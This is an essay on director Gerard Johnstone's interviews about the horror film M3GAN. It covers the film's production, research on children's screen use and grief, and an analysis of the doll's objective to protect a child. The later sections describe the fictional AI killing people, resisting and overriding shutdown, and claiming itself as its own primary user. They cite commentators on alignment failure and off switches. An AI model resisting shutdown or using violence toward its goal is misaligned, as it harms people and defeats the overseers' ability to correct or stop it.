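# Gerard Johnstone on AI companions for children and the film M3GAN

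## The film, its director and the interviews

*M3GAN* is a horror comedy about a robot doll that protects an orphaned girl by killing people. It opened in American cinemas in January 2023, a few weeks after the chatbot ChatGPT was released, and became an unexpected hit. Its director, the New Zealander Gerard Johnstone, told interviewers that the film was an allegory of bringing up children among phones and tablets, and some of the interviews also covered artificial intelligence (AI). The doll is a fictional AI companion, a program or robot designed to converse and keep up a lasting relationship with its user. Toy companies have since begun to sell real AI companions for children, which adds interest to his remarks. He spoke as a film-maker and father of two who was promoting a film.

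Johnstone comes from Invercargill, at the southern end of New Zealand. Before film school in Auckland, he worked in an Australian meat works and made ovens in Christchurch, the Otago Daily Times reported in *From meat works to making waves in Hollywood*. He twice won 48Hours, a contest in which teams make a short film in a weekend. According to the screen archive NZ On Screen, he spent some of the prize money on a comedy pilot that did not lead to a series. TV3 then showed two seasons of *The Jaquie Brown Diaries* (2008–2009), his sitcom in which the television presenter Jaquie Brown plays a monstrous version of herself.

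Johnstone's first feature, *Housebound* (2014), which he wrote, directed and edited, is about a young woman who moves back in with her mother in a haunted house. He thought of it as a comedy, and said in Film Stories' *M3gan interview* that he went back and studied how horror films work only after seeing the first cut. Its mix of comedy and horror got him the job of directing *M3GAN*. The New Zealand Film Commission quotes the producer Jason Blum praising the balance of dread and odd humour in *Housebound*. Between the two films, Johnstone worked in television and raised his sons, who were eight and ten when *M3GAN* came out. When /Film asked him in *M3GAN Director Gerard Johnstone On How To Balance Comedy With Creepiness* whether parenthood explained the long gap, he answered "pretty much". He later wrote and directed the sequel, *M3GAN 2.0* (2025).

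### The plot

Eight-year-old Cady loses both parents in a car crash and goes to live with her aunt Gemma, a roboticist at the Seattle toy company Funki. Gemma has been secretly using company resources to build the Model 3 Generative Android, or M3GAN, a child-sized doll meant to keep lonely children company. A test goes wrong, and her boss, David, orders her to stop. Gemma and Cady get on badly until Cady finds Bruce, a robot from Gemma's college days, and Cady's enjoyment of the robot prompts Gemma to finish M3GAN. She pairs the doll with Cady, which registers Cady as its primary user, and tells it to protect her from harm. David now wants to sell M3GAN.

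The doll takes over much of the parenting. Cady grows so attached to it that her therapist and Gemma's colleagues, Tess and Cole, start to worry. After a neighbour's dog attacks Cady and the doll, the doll kills the dog. It rips an ear off Brandon, a boy who has bullied Cady, and chases him down a hill onto a road, where a car kills him. Then it murders the neighbour, Celia.

Gemma finds the doll's video logs corrupted or missing. She switches the doll off and takes it to the lab, and Cady, distraught, slaps her. Funki's investors approve the launch anyway. While Gemma drives Cady home, Tess and Cole try to shut the doll down for good, but it switches itself on, nearly hangs Cole, causes an explosion, and kills David and his assistant on the way out. At Gemma's house, it announces that it will be Cady's only guardian. Cady uses Bruce to tear it in half, and when the top half attacks her,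 she stabs its processing chip with a screwdriver. As she and Gemma leave, a camera in the smart-home system turns toward them.

### Who made what

Universal Pictures' *M3GAN* page credits the story to Akela Cooper and James Wan and the screenplay to Cooper alone, though Johnstone did much of the explaining of the film's premise. Wan, the director of *Saw* and *The Conjuring*, runs the production company Atomic Monster. Its staff already wanted a killer-doll film when they met Cooper, then a television writer with two unsold horror scripts. She recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *The writer behind ‘M3GAN’ on its bonkers horror* (2023) that the executive Judson Scott had the idea in an American Girl doll shop, and that the pitch was *Child's Play* meets *Chopping Mall*, a killer-doll film crossed with one about robots in a shopping centre. Wan remembered the formula as *Annabelle* meets *The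 Terminator*, according to The Writing Studio's *M3GAN*. Cooper told Mendelson, in *‘M3GAN’ Screenwriter Akela Cooper Says She Hopes Her Killer Doll Success Can*, that Atomic Monster wanted AI and nothing supernatural.

Cooper created the human characters, drawing on her own family. Years earlier, her sister had named her as the relative who would take in two small children if the worst happened, and Cooper had felt wholly unequipped for it. She turned that experience into the crash, the orphan and the overwhelmed aunt in a treatment of about six pages, as she told The Nerds of Color in *Deconstructing ‘M3GAN’ with Screenwriter Akela Cooper* (2023). She also came up with the moral, which she described to the Los Angeles Times as "you can't pawn off human beings onto technology". In The Writing Studio's account, she also describes the therapist's warning about Cady's bond with the doll and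 says Wan asked that Gemma's own instruction drive the killings.

*James Wan and Jason Blum Reunite for Killer Doll Movie ‘M3GAN’* (Pearson, 2018) reported on 19 July that the film had a director and a script by Cooper. Empire's *James Wan Producing New Doll Horror M3GAN For Blumhouse* named Johnstone as the director and described a doll that bonds with its maker's orphaned niece and becomes overprotective. It also quoted Wan as saying that the concept was about relying too much on technology. Johnstone said in Rue Morgue's *Exclusive Interview* that he was offered the job directly and never had to pitch for it.

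Johnstone's best-known addition is the dance the doll performs in a corridor before it kills David. Cooper had written a killing spree there, with no dancing. Johnstone imagined a disco shuffle, and the dance instructor Kylie Norris, the movement coach Jed Brophy and the young performer Amie Donald turned it into something stranger. Johnstone also had the doll sing the pop song "Titanium" after hearing a version on toy piano, as he recalled in /Film's second interview with him, *M3GAN Director Gerard Johnstone On A.I., The Future Of The Series*. West (2023), in *M3GAN director talks designing a new horror icon, exploring grief through absurdity*, quotes him on making the doll as tall as Cady and as elegant as a 1950s film star, partly to distinguish it from Chucky, the doll in *Child's Play*.

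It is less clear how much of the script Johnstone rewrote. Weiss (2023), in *'M3GAN' started out as a straight-up horror film*, inferred from an *Empire* interview that Johnstone had done an uncredited rewrite and added the satire. In the words quoted, Johnstone said only that the project reached him as a horror film and that he was excited by what he might "twist it into". Earlier, in January 2023, he told Sowman-Lund (2023), in *The New Zealander responsible for M3GAN, the buzziest film in the world*, that the allegory about technology and children was already clear in the script, although the finished film was quite different from what he first read. In 2025, in Creative Screenwriting's *Megan Impossible*, he said that Cooper had "nailed" the script and that his own job had been to lean into the allegory and the parenting subtext.

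That last version fits the 2018 announcement best. The theme was already there, and he expanded it, certainly with new scenes and probably with a fair amount of new dialogue. Some changes came from circumstance rather than anyone's plan. One actress could not return to New Zealand for reshoots, so the production needed a new ending, which Johnstone told 1News he preferred to the one he had planned (*M3GAN director Gerard Johnstone on sequels, shooting in New Zealand*, 2023). He also told /Film that the question of whether Cady would side with Gemma or the doll emerged late, partly because of such limits. Cooper, talking to Mendelson, described Cady's choice as something she had wanted from the script. Both may be right, since a choice in the script can still need work in the edit, but the difference shows that one person's memory of a joint production is weak evidence.

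### Dates and takings

The producers meant to start shooting in late 2018 but waited to see how the 2019 remake of *Child's Play* would do. The pandemic then pushed the production from Montreal to Auckland. The move also ended the Christmas setting of Cooper's first draft, which had its climax in front of a tree. Filming began in June 2021 and finished in mid-August, with reshoots later. The first trailer appeared on 11 October 2022, and M3GAN's dance spread across TikTok.

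OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *M3GAN* premiered in Los Angeles a week later, on 7 December, and opened in the United States on 6 January 2023. Johnstone finished the main shoot more than a year before most people had talked to a chatbot like ChatGPT, and he was giving interviews just as they began to.

*M3GAN* cost $12 million to make and grossed about $182 million worldwide. *M3GAN 2.0*, in which the doll becomes an ally against a military robot, grossed about $39 million on a budget between $15 million and $25 million.

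### The interviews

Johnstone's statements about the first film come mostly from a few weeks of publicity. The earliest interviews date from December 2022, when JoBlo met all four people named in the title of its *James Wan, Jason Blum, Allison Williams, and Gerard Johnstone Talk M3GAN* (2023). Film and horror sites did most of the interviews. Collider spoke to him before the release, mainly about tone, and Daily Dead spoke to him at a press day, where he said there was a good deal of himself in Gemma. *Allison Williams And Gerard Johnstone On Bringing M3GAN To Life*, published by the entertainment retailer Zavvi, contains his fullest complaint about phones and tablets as babysitters. The New Zealand press interviewed him slightly later, around the local release on 12 January 2023, and paid more attention to the film's New Zealand cast and humour. He also gave 1News a detailed account of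 how the crew operated the doll.

| Interview | Date | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Film Stories | Late 2022, published January 2023 | His career, and what Cooper's script already contained |
| West, for GamesRadar+ and *Total Film* | 5 January 2023 | Grief, the missing off switch, the wording of the doll's instruction |
| /Film, first interview | January 2023 | The parenting allegory and his own failings as a parent |
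| Daily Dead | Opening weekend, January 2023 | His likeness to Gemma |
| Collider | Shortly before 6 January 2023 | How far off he thought the technology was |
| Rue Morgue | January 2023 | Children and devices, and how he got the job |
| Zavvi | Around the release | Screen time in his own family |
| Sowman-Lund, for The Spinoff | 14 January 2023 | The allegory in the original script |
| 1News | 18 January 2023 | His frustration as a parent, and trying ChatGPT with his child |
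| /Film, second interview | January 2023 | ChatGPT, a technical consultant, the making of the dance |

Other interviews, including the one in Creative Screenwriting, date from the summer of 2025 and concern the sequel. In Hot Press' *M3GAN 2.0 director Gerard Johnstone* (2025), Johnstone said the question was now less whether AI is dangerous than what to do given that it is here. Gingold (2025), in *Exclusive Interview*, talked to him for *Rue Morgue* about exploring AI in the new film. In Gray's *Director Gerard Johnstone on embracing a more ambitious tone*, he explained that audiences seemed to want a redemption story for the doll.

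The interviews are limited as sources in some ways. Collider's consists of five short exchanges, and the Daily Dead interviewer says before the last question that time is nearly up. /Film and 1News say they edited their interviews for length, and Creative Screenwriting paraphrases much of what Johnstone said. When The Nerds of Color asked Cooper about a sequel, she laughed and said she knew better than to answer with a Universal executive on the call.

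Repetition is a bigger problem, because ten articles with the same line are closer to one prepared answer than to ten pieces of evidence. Johnstone told /Film that the film was an allegory about parenting in the 21st century, and told Daily Dead the same in nearly the same words. He calls it a morality tale about parenting in the 21st century in a Writing Studio article that looks like the studio's production notes, since its long quotation from Blum appears almost verbatim on the New Zealand Film Commission's page. His less rehearsed remarks are better evidence, such as his admission to /Film that he had put his failings as a parent on the screen, though such an admission is also good publicity.

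Johnstone's memory for detail is imprecise. In January 2023 he told 1News that he had shot the film three years earlier, but filming had begun only about nineteen months before. The error is minor, but it is a reason to be careful with the 2025 interviews, which he gave longer after making the first film and while promoting its sequel. He told Creative Screenwriting that the doll was never evil for its own sake and did everything to protect Cady. That is a fair reading of the plot, but it also suits a sequel in which the killer has become the heroine. The interviews from 2022 and 2023 are therefore a better guide to what he had in mind while making *M3GAN*.

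## Devices in place of a parent's attention

Johnstone told Rue Morgue that as a new father he struggled to keep his two boys entertained, because a parent soon runs out of impressions and funny characters. A phone or tablet would hold their attention for hours, which was useful while he cooked dinner, but he felt it could not be good for them. In Ryder's Zavvi interview, *Allison Williams And Gerard Johnstone Introduce Us To M3GAN*, he said that phones and tablets had become "virtual babysitters". He complained that children no longer got together to watch films but played Minecraft on their own, and he found it hard to police his sons' hours on devices when other parents did not police their own children's.

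Johnstone was equally critical of adults. He told Sowman-Lund that when his children ran into the bedroom, the first thing they saw was their parents on their phones. He told Daily Dead that, like Gemma, he had been unprepared for parenthood, and that he had learned from the film to spend time with his children even when his work seemed important. In the notes that The Writing Studio published, he described parents who expect to have time for their children once they have settled their careers and finances, "but by then they're not kids anymore".

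Concern about devices replacing a parent's attention is partly about what screens do to a child and partly about what an absent parent fails to do. Research on screen time mostly covers the effects of screens. A father can regret the evenings he missed even if the tablet did no harm.

### Do devices harm children before anyone knows?

Johnstone never laid out a formal argument, but his answer to Rue Morgue contains one:

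1. Devices give tired parents some relief.
2. They hold a child's attention for hours.
3. Nobody really knows yet what that does to children.
4. Technology companies release products first and find out about the effects later.
5. So the damage is done before anyone understands it.

Devices can give parents relief without leaving the child worse off. Johnstone told Hot Press in 2025 that an AI tool that saved him five hours of research would give him five more hours with his sons. In the film, however, Gemma spends the time the doll saves her on her job.

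The conclusion is where the argument is weakest. If nobody knows the effects, harm *might* come before knowledge, but it might also never come. Johnstone fills the gap with a hunch that "this can't be good". Everything then depends on whether the hunch is right, and on whether the research was as thin as he thought in January 2023. (His wife had been handing him magazine articles on AI and cyberpsychology during the production, he said in the notes, and waking him when he fell asleep over them.)

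In 2025 Roberta Vasconcellos, Michael Noetel and colleagues pooled much of the research, some of it decades old, in a meta-analysis in the journal *Psychological Bulletin*. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study of 292,000 children finds screen use both predicts and follows emotional struggles* that they went through more than 23,000 records and combined 117 longitudinal studies, which follow the same children over time. Each study measured both screen use and socioemotional problems, such as anxiety, aggression or trouble with other children, in children under ten at least twice, six months or more apart. The team could therefore test whether screen use predicted later problems, after allowing for those a child already had, and whether children with problems went on to use screens more.

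Screen use predicted later problems and problems predicted later screen use, but both effects were small, with a standardised coefficient of 0.06 in each direction. On this estimate, a child whose screen use was one standard deviation above average would later score 0.06 standard deviations higher on problems. That would be less than one point on an IQ-type scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of screens on problems ran from 0.02 to 0.11, so even the top of the range is modest.

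The coefficient for video games was larger, at 0.32, or nearly five points on the same scale. The tendency of troubled children to play more was stronger still, at 0.44. The overall effect of screens on problems more than doubled when measurements were more than four years apart. The researchers found no significant association among children who kept within recommended limits. The evidence therefore supports Johnstone's complaint about Minecraft more than his worry about tablets in general, although the gaming figure combines very different games. Noetel wants studies that separate educational games from violent ones.

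In the film, Gemma gives a machine to a child who is already miserable, whereas Johnstone's stories about his sons don't show emotional problems leading to screen use. In Australian Catholic University's *Children's screen use and emotional problems fuel each other over time*, Noetel described a vicious cycle in which adults sometimes hand screens to struggling children, who then seem to struggle more.

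Noetel told Dolan that the analysis was about as close as one can get to evidence that screens cause the problems without randomly cutting screens for thousands of children. Parenting style, family stress or income could still drive both screen use and distress. Most of the studies relied on parents' or children's own reports of screen use, and they covered smartphones and social media less well than older screens. One randomised trial did have families cut their screen time. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to secondary analysis of an RCT on screen media use and mental health*, Ben Carter, a medical statistician at King's College London, noted that some mental health symptoms fell after only two weeks, but that the trial counted television along with other screens and some of its analyses may have had too few participants.

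Milton reports in *No link found between kids' screen use and emotional, behavioural or social problems later* that a British team followed 2,598 Scottish children from age five to fifteen and found little evidence that screen time predicted later difficulties. Children who used screens very heavily at five had more psychosocial difficulties by ten, but these had gone by fifteen.

Pete Etchells, a psychologist at Bath Spa University who wrote a book on screen time, told Sutton (2024), in *‘It's down to you to be more reflective around screen use’*, that "screen time" is a meaningless thing to talk about. He said that when researchers replace people's own estimates with records from their phones, the apparent harms shrink, disappear or even reverse. One reason may be that people who keep hearing that screens are bad for them come to believe it and answer surveys accordingly. In his view, a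 hundred surveys that find the same correlation amount to one very big study, which still cannot show cause. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a cohort study looking at screen use*, he added that links between screens and bad outcomes commonly weaken or vanish once researchers account for other factors in a child's life. The BBC cites a 2021 review of 33 studies that found screens played "little role in mental health concerns".

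Etchells's point about self-reports fully applies to the 2025 meta-analysis. His point about repeated surveys applies less, because the pooled studies followed children over time. The average effect appears to be small and may not be entirely real, while heavy gaming and very heavy use by young children deserve more concern. This evidence falls well short of showing that a generation has already been damaged. Johnstone was wrong that the research was missing, but right that it left the causal question open, especially for the newest devices.

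His charge against the companies has somewhat more support. Most digital platforms aim to boost engagement and profit rather than children's development, according to a policy statement from the American Academy of Pediatrics (2026). Etchells answered this charge too, telling Sutton that every manufacturer wants people to use its product, and that deliberate addiction would be a terrible business plan because users would burn out and governments would step in. But a company can cause side effects without intending to and learn about them too late, and official advice has certainly lagged. A paediatrician quoted by Coffey (2026), in *New AAP ‘Screen Time’ Recommendations Focus Less on Screens, More on Family Time*, said the academy's idea of screen time came from research on television. The academy set its limits in 2016, six years after the first iPad, and took another ten years to replace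 them.

### What the guidance asks of parents

In its new advice, the academy puts less weight on counting hours. It asks families to consider the individual child, the content, whether the child is using media to calm down, what the media crowd out, and how the family talks about media. It also tells parents to watch their own habits, the subject of Johnstone's bedroom scene. The accompanying technical report, *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents* (2026), calls screen time "just the tip of the iceberg" and treats laws, communities and commercial incentives as underlying factors.

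England still recommends time limits for young children. Education Hub's *New advice for parents on screen time for young children* (2026) recommends only shared screen activities for children under two and no more than an hour a day from two to five, with no screens at meals or in the hour before bed. Etchells replied, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to guidance from the Department for Education for parents*, that no strong evidence supports hard limits by age, but he endorsed the emphasis on using screens together.

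That emphasis applies to the tablet at dinner time. *Screen Use, Child Development and Family Involvement in Children Aged 2–7 Years*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 39% of children who watched without a parent had high emotional lability (quick, strong mood swings), compared with 25% of those whose parents watched with them. The difference is large, but it doesn't show that watching alone causes the mood swings. Parents worn out by a volatile child may be more likely to let the child watch without them to get half an hour alone in the kitchen.

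Johnstone's own ideal is a shared screen. He felt his sons were missing out on watching films with friends, including, he admitted to Ryder, the sort he had been too young for himself. Etchells would probably approve of children watching together, though not of those films. But Etchells is wary of the familiar story in which a father ignores his child for his phone and suddenly realises his mistake. Parents already feel enough shame, he told Sutton, and when his own daughter wants his attention, he tries to turn the phone into something they can use together.

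### A doll for a grieving child

Johnstone told GamesRadar+ that a parent who sees a child's sadness first wants to stop it. Gemma, who knows no child psychology, tries to suppress Cady's sadness as quickly as she can, and so denies her the chance to complete "the natural grief cycle".

The film sets this up in its first minute with an advertisement for a robot pet aimed at children whose real pets have died. Cady has one beside her in the car, where she plays on a tablet while her parents bicker about her screen time, as Christ and Pop Culture's *M3GAN and Attachment Theory* recounts. The psychotherapist Candis Green, who discussed the film on her podcast, noticed that it shows no funeral after the car crash, and that Gemma avoids Cady's closed door at night while the girl cries behind it. Gemma soon returns to work.

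A toy can comfort a grieving child while an adult still looks after her. It can also distract her for a few hours, or replace the adult's care. M3GAN does all three at different moments, and Johnstone doesn't distinguish between them in his account.

During a demonstration for investors, Cady becomes sad remembering her parents. The doll drops its planned routine and asks for a happy story about her mother, and Cady describes a cockroach that crawled out of her schoolbag and up her mother's arm. The doll records the story and promises to keep it safe. It comforts Cady by getting her to talk about her mother, which Gemma has not managed, rather than by suppressing her sadness. Alexandratos (2023), in *M3GAN Disrupts What Kids Need Toys to Do*, still finds something sinister in the scene. Children use toys to carry their stories to other people, Alexandratos argues, whereas the doll stores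 Cady's story and lets it go no further. Gemma does hear the story and weeps, but she hears it during a sales pitch.

By then the doll is also replacing Gemma. Her promotional video shows it reminding Cady to wash her hands and use a coaster, chores that Gemma presents as a nuisance. Kinolab's *M3GAN (2022)*, a catalogue of scenes from the film, lists an argument in which Gemma's colleague Tess questions whether the doll should assist parents or replace them, and a therapy session that the doll interrupts. Afterwards the therapist, Lydia, warns Gemma that the doll is keeping Cady from forming healthy bonds with people after her parents' deaths. She asks how a child can grow with "a toy that is impossible to let go of". Alexandratos, who still keeps a childhood teddy bear close by, sees no need to let go of toys at all. But a teddy bear doesn't replace a parent, and Lydia's worry makes most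 sense as a worry about the doll doing so.

When Gemma takes the doll away, Cady kicks, screams, curses, throws a chair, pulls a knife on Lydia and slaps Gemma. Gemma apologises for her inattention and tells Cady that the doll was only a distraction from her loss and could not mend it. On Johnstone's theory, this is the grief that Gemma tried to shut away. Attachment theory, the psychiatrist John Bowlby's account of children's bonds with their carers, offers another reading. Young children commonly scream and cling when they lose contact with the person who looks after them. Cady has lost both parents and is now losing the doll that took over her care, so she may be grieving for the doll as much as for them. The scene only works if Cady has become attached to the doll, though Green holds that people cannot attach to technology in any meaningful way, and that attachment makes "distraction"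 too mild a word for what Gemma allowed.

### Is there a natural grief cycle?

Johnstone did not say what he meant by the phrase, but it recalls the five stages of denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. The psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross proposed them in 1969 after interviewing people who were dying, and the public later applied them to mourners. The evidence that people go through them in a fixed order is weak. In 2007 Paul Maciejewski and colleagues reported on 233 bereaved adults in Connecticut. Several feelings peaked in roughly the order that a stage theory predicts, but acceptance was the most common response even in the early months, and yearning for the dead person was stronger than either anger or depression. Most of the participants were older people whose spouses had died of natural causes, so the study is poor evidence of how an eight-year-old would grieve after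 a car crash. It gives no reason to expect her to pass through a set cycle and be finished.

In 1999, the psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut proposed a different account, the dual process model. A bereaved person sometimes attends to the loss, by crying, remembering or looking at photographs, and sometimes to new tasks, roles and relationships. In their view, healthy coping means moving back and forth between the two and taking time off from grief altogether. They developed the model for people who had lost a partner, and researchers have since extended it to families.

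On this view Gemma's impulse is less foolish than Johnstone made it sound. An afternoon with Bruce, the old college robot, could be the kind of break a grieving child needs. Avoidance becomes dangerous when a child does nothing else, and Cady does get to remember her mother with the doll. But she has no person to remember her with, and research on bereaved children suggests that this matters a great deal. J. William Worden and Phyllis Silverman followed 125 school-age children for two years after the death of a parent, and how well the surviving parent was coping was among the best predictors of how the children fared. Cady has no surviving parent, only Gemma, who has lost a sister and barely mentions it. Johnstone was right that Cady needed something Gemma was not giving her, but she needed Gemma's company, and a doll that made her cry more often would not have provided that.

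### The dance on TikTok

The M3GAN trailer drew 150 million views within a week, by Ryder's count, largely because people copied the doll's dance on TikTok. Johnstone was not on social media, according to Wan. In Gray's 2025 article *M3GAN 2.0 director Gerard Johnstone on bettering sequels*, he acknowledged the irony that the dance from his film about the harms of devices went viral on TikTok. He told Hot Press that the craze "went against the entire point of the film" and that he had fought to keep the dance out of the trailer, but was glad he had been ignored.

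Principle may not have been his reason. Allison Williams, who plays Gemma and was an executive producer, recalled in January 2023 that the debate over the trailer was about whether to save the dance as a surprise for the cinema. Universal's marketing department won, and according to Green, the studio then toned down the gore so that the teenagers sharing the clip could get in to see the film. Many of them went with friends. Johnstone told Sowman-Lund it was sweet that people were enjoying the film as a group, which was what he had wanted for his sons.

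## A robot told to protect a child

Gemma says the doll's goal is, in West's wording, to "protect Cady from harm, both physical and emotional". A fan transcription, Movie Quotes and More's *Megan movie quotes*, has the same words. AI researchers call this an objective, meaning a goal that someone gives a machine to achieve. In 2025 Johnstone traced everything the doll does back to its objective. That explanation fits the first killing well, the later ones less and less, and the doll's final attack on Cady hardly at all.

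### From protection to killing

The blog post *Assorted thoughts on M3GAN* observes that the instruction looks perfectly in line with human values until a machine takes it literally. Gemma never defines "harm", and almost anything worthwhile that an eight-year-old does, from climbing a tree to starting school, carries some risk of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his *Movie Review* (2023) that protecting Cady from harm is a different goal from doing what is best for her. He thinks the doll interprets its instruction generously, since it never drugs her to keep her safe.

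Including emotional harm makes the problem worse, because it can cover any upset. The doll scans Cady's face and scores each emotion it finds. *Domestic AI is the New Monstrous-Feminine*, a scholarly article on the film, notes that Cady's trust score is 5 when they first meet and 56 when she shows the doll around the house. When Cady tears up in a session with her therapist, Lydia, the doll accuses Lydia of making her cry. Lydia says she didn't intend to, and the doll replies that it happened anyway. If all tears count as harm, a therapist who helps a child grieve would be treated the same as a bully.

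Nothing in the instruction protects anyone else. Gemma admits to her colleagues that she didn't have time to set parental controls before switching the doll on. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he saw the film, found this sort of explanation faintly ludicrous. In his *Movie Review*, he called the murders a "trivially fixable alignment failure". He argued that a machine clever enough to care for a child could also understand the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. That law forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, and it overrides the robot's duty to obey.

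Mowshowitz replied that the doll already has ranked rules, with protecting Cady first and obeying Gemma second. Nearly everything Gemma does affects Cady's safety, so the first rule soon overrides the second. A firm ban on killing would probably have saved the doll's four human victims, but the doll could still have driven away Cady's therapist and her aunt. Asimov's law also helps less than it seems to, because it relies on the same word Gemma left undefined, "harm", and applies it to everyone.

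The doll has to work out for itself how to protect Cady, and Gemma sets it some poor examples. When it asks about death, she says everything dies and they shouldn't make a big deal of it. After the neighbour's dog bites Cady, Gemma says that if the owner won't put the dog down, she will. She then goes to the police, who can do nothing. Mowshowitz counts Gemma's remarks among the causes of the killings. The doll later complains that Gemma gave it a learning module and hoped it would figure things out.

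The doll cannot protect Cady while it is switched off, so its objective gives it a reason to stay on even if it has no fear of death.

### The iPhone that refuses to turn off

Johnstone told West in January 2023 that he and his colleagues thought of the doll as "a walking, talking iPhone". He imagined an owner who has had enough of the phone trying to unplug it, and the phone answering that it isn't ready to be turned off. If thinking machines have "no actual off button", he asked, "what are we setting ourselves up for?" He didn't explain why a machine would refuse, but one possible reason is the instruction in his film to protect a child, which the doll couldn't follow if it were turned off.

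The doll has an off command. When Gemma says "turn off", it usually complies at first. In one early scene in the lab it stays awake, and Gemma says it must still be paired with Cady, which makes this look like a permissions problem. Later the doll tries to talk Gemma out of shutting it down, then overrides the mechanism, and finally fights her.

The off command always depends on the doll's own software to carry it out. Aaronson wondered why the doll's makers couldn't just flip a switch or remove the battery. A switch that cut the power directly would have largely answered Johnstone's question, provided someone could reach it.

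### A badly stated goal or a bad upbringing

By the time of the sequel, Johnstone was defending the doll, which had killed four people and a dog. He told Creative Screenwriting that it was "never evil for evil's sake", and called it an "avenging angel" when he spoke to Gray. In L'Barrow's *M3GAN 2.0 director Gerard Johnstone explains how Tom Cruise inspired a scene*, he said that the doll "did her job" and was then killed for doing "one thing wrong", and that there should at least have been a conversation about rehabilitation. He was partly joking, and called the idea absurd.

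It is unclear when he came to see the doll this way. He told Gray that he was careful during the first film never to let the doll do anything that felt merely malicious. But in the Motion Picture Association's *“M3GAN 2.0” Writer/Director Gerard Johnstone on Killer Tech, Callbacks, and Respecting Genre*, he linked the idea to a visit he made to Silicon Valley after the first film came out. People there told him that AI was a projection of our hopes and fears, and he "started to think" of the doll as neither good nor bad, an AI "just really following an objective". The later date seems more likely, because in January 2023 he told West that he always knew the doll would "ultimately be sinister".

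His defence gives two explanations of what went wrong. The first is that Gemma stated the goal badly and the machine did as she said. In The Writing Studio's *M3GAN 2.0*, Johnstone mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI, programmed to make paperclips, destroys the world to do it. The second explanation is that Gemma brought the doll up badly. Johnstone told Creative Screenwriting that the films are about what happens "when you don't train it right", and that AI, like a child, needs raising. He told Rue Morgue that the sequel is about how the doll "has been parented" and what Gemma owes it.

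In another interview with Gray, Johnstone conflated a bad instruction with neglect. He said the doll was an extension of everything Gemma had taught it and was "just doing what she was told to do". But the two faults need different remedies. More attention from its maker wouldn't fix Bostrom's paperclip machine while paperclips remained its only goal, and a neglected learner could go wrong even with a good instruction.

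The film supports both diagnoses. The doll's hostility to Lydia would follow from its instruction no matter who raised it, while its casual attitude to death seems more like something it learned from Gemma. The second diagnosis suits Johnstone's parenting allegory better and gives the doll a grievance. In their last confrontation, according to the synopsis on The Movie Spoiler, the doll tells Gemma that it thought they had a real relationship while she was building it, before she left it to learn alone and prepared to sell it as just another toy. The scene is good, but if the doll is acting on a grievance, it is no longer only following its objective.

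### Did the victims threaten Cady?

If Johnstone is right, each of the doll's attacks should make sense as an attempt to protect Cady. An attack that keeps the doll running, or keeps it with Cady, can also count as protection, as long as the doll wants those things for her sake.

| Target | Threat to Cady | Threat to the doll |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey, the dog | Bit her arm | Attacked and damaged it |
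| Brandon | Crushed a spiky chestnut into her palm | Carried it off, slapped it and pulled its hair |
| Celia | Owned the dog and harassed the household | Seemed to suspect it over the dog's disappearance |
| David | None | Little: he wanted to launch it as a product |
| Kurt | None | Saw it kill David |
| Gemma (survives) | None | Meant to shut it down |
| Cady (survives) | Not applicable | Turned the robot Bruce on it |

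The killing of the dog fits Johnstone's account best. The dog had hurt Cady, there was still a hole in the fence, and the police had done nothing. Mowshowitz finds it hard to call this killing a failure of the doll's goals. Williams, Kearns and Owens (2025), ethicists writing about the sequel in *M3GAN 2.0*, describe the whole rampage as an overzealous attempt to protect Cady, which is about right for the dog.

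Brandon is a harder case because, although he hurts Cady first, the doll attacks only after he has run off with it, thrown it to the ground and pulled its hair. By then it is defending itself. It tells him that boys without manners grow up to be bad men, tears off part of his ear, and announces that this is the part where he runs. That sounds like punishment, though perhaps also a warning to leave Cady alone. He runs onto a road and is killed by a car. The doll may not have meant him to die, since few people who run onto a road are hit. But when it scans Cady afterwards, she is anxious and fearful, and her guilt stands at 100 points. By the doll's own test, his death has harmed her, and a machine pursuing only its objective should have treated this as a disaster. Instead, when Cady asks whether it pushed him, it avoids the question and promises to keep her safe.

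Celia had been accusing Gemma of taking the dog, and seemed to suspect the doll too, which she took for a real girl. Killing Celia removes a nuisance and a possible witness. Mowshowitz calls her a reasonably credible threat but considers this the least justified of the killings. The method is even harder to reconcile with Johnstone's claim that he avoided anything malicious. The doll pins Celia to a wall with a power washer, shoots a nail through her hand and sprays pesticide in her face, none of which was necessary to protect Cady.

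Mowshowitz explains the doll's showmanship by its training data. Gemma's company recorded children through its toys and trained the doll on the recordings, and children gloat. That could account for the taunting, but then the doll is copying behaviour that does nothing for its goal.

The killings of David and Kurt have even less to do with Cady. Tess and Cole, whom the doll nearly kills in the lab, were at least trying to take it apart, whereas David wanted to sell it. The doll finds him in a corridor, dances, chases him into a lift with the blade of a paper cutter, and kills him. It then kills his assistant, Kurt, and makes the deaths look like a murder-suicide, using the files Kurt had stolen from the company as his motive. Kurt's death helps to hide David's, but David's at most helps the doll to escape, and the dance was unnecessary for that.

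Gemma is the main threat to the doll's place in Cady's life, though she is no danger to Cady. The doll first offers to raise Cady while Gemma gets on with her work. When Gemma refuses, it plans to push a pen into her brain and keep her alive but helpless. It needs a living guardian in the house because Cady's grandparents in Florida have offered to take her. Of everything the doll does, this plan most resembles the behavior of Bostrom's machine, which pursues one goal even when doing so no longer makes sense. But the doll has stopped taking emotional harm into account. Cady, who has already lost both parents, would have to live with what it had done to her aunt.

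### The attack on Cady

After Cady uses Bruce to tear the doll in half, the doll calls her an "ungrateful little bitch". When she orders it to turn off, it replies, in the exchange quoted by Movie Mistakes, that this no longer works because it has a new primary user, "me". It then attacks her, which no reading of "protect Cady from harm" could justify.

Aaronson thought the film abandons its own logic here. He admired the first 80% because the doll murders only to further its mission, but he saw the rest as a knowing, campy killing spree for the audience's benefit. *Assorted thoughts on M3GAN* makes a similar complaint and suggests a better line, in which the doll says it has disabled the off switch because it can't protect Cady once Gemma turns it off. That line would have kept the doll's objective intact to the end.

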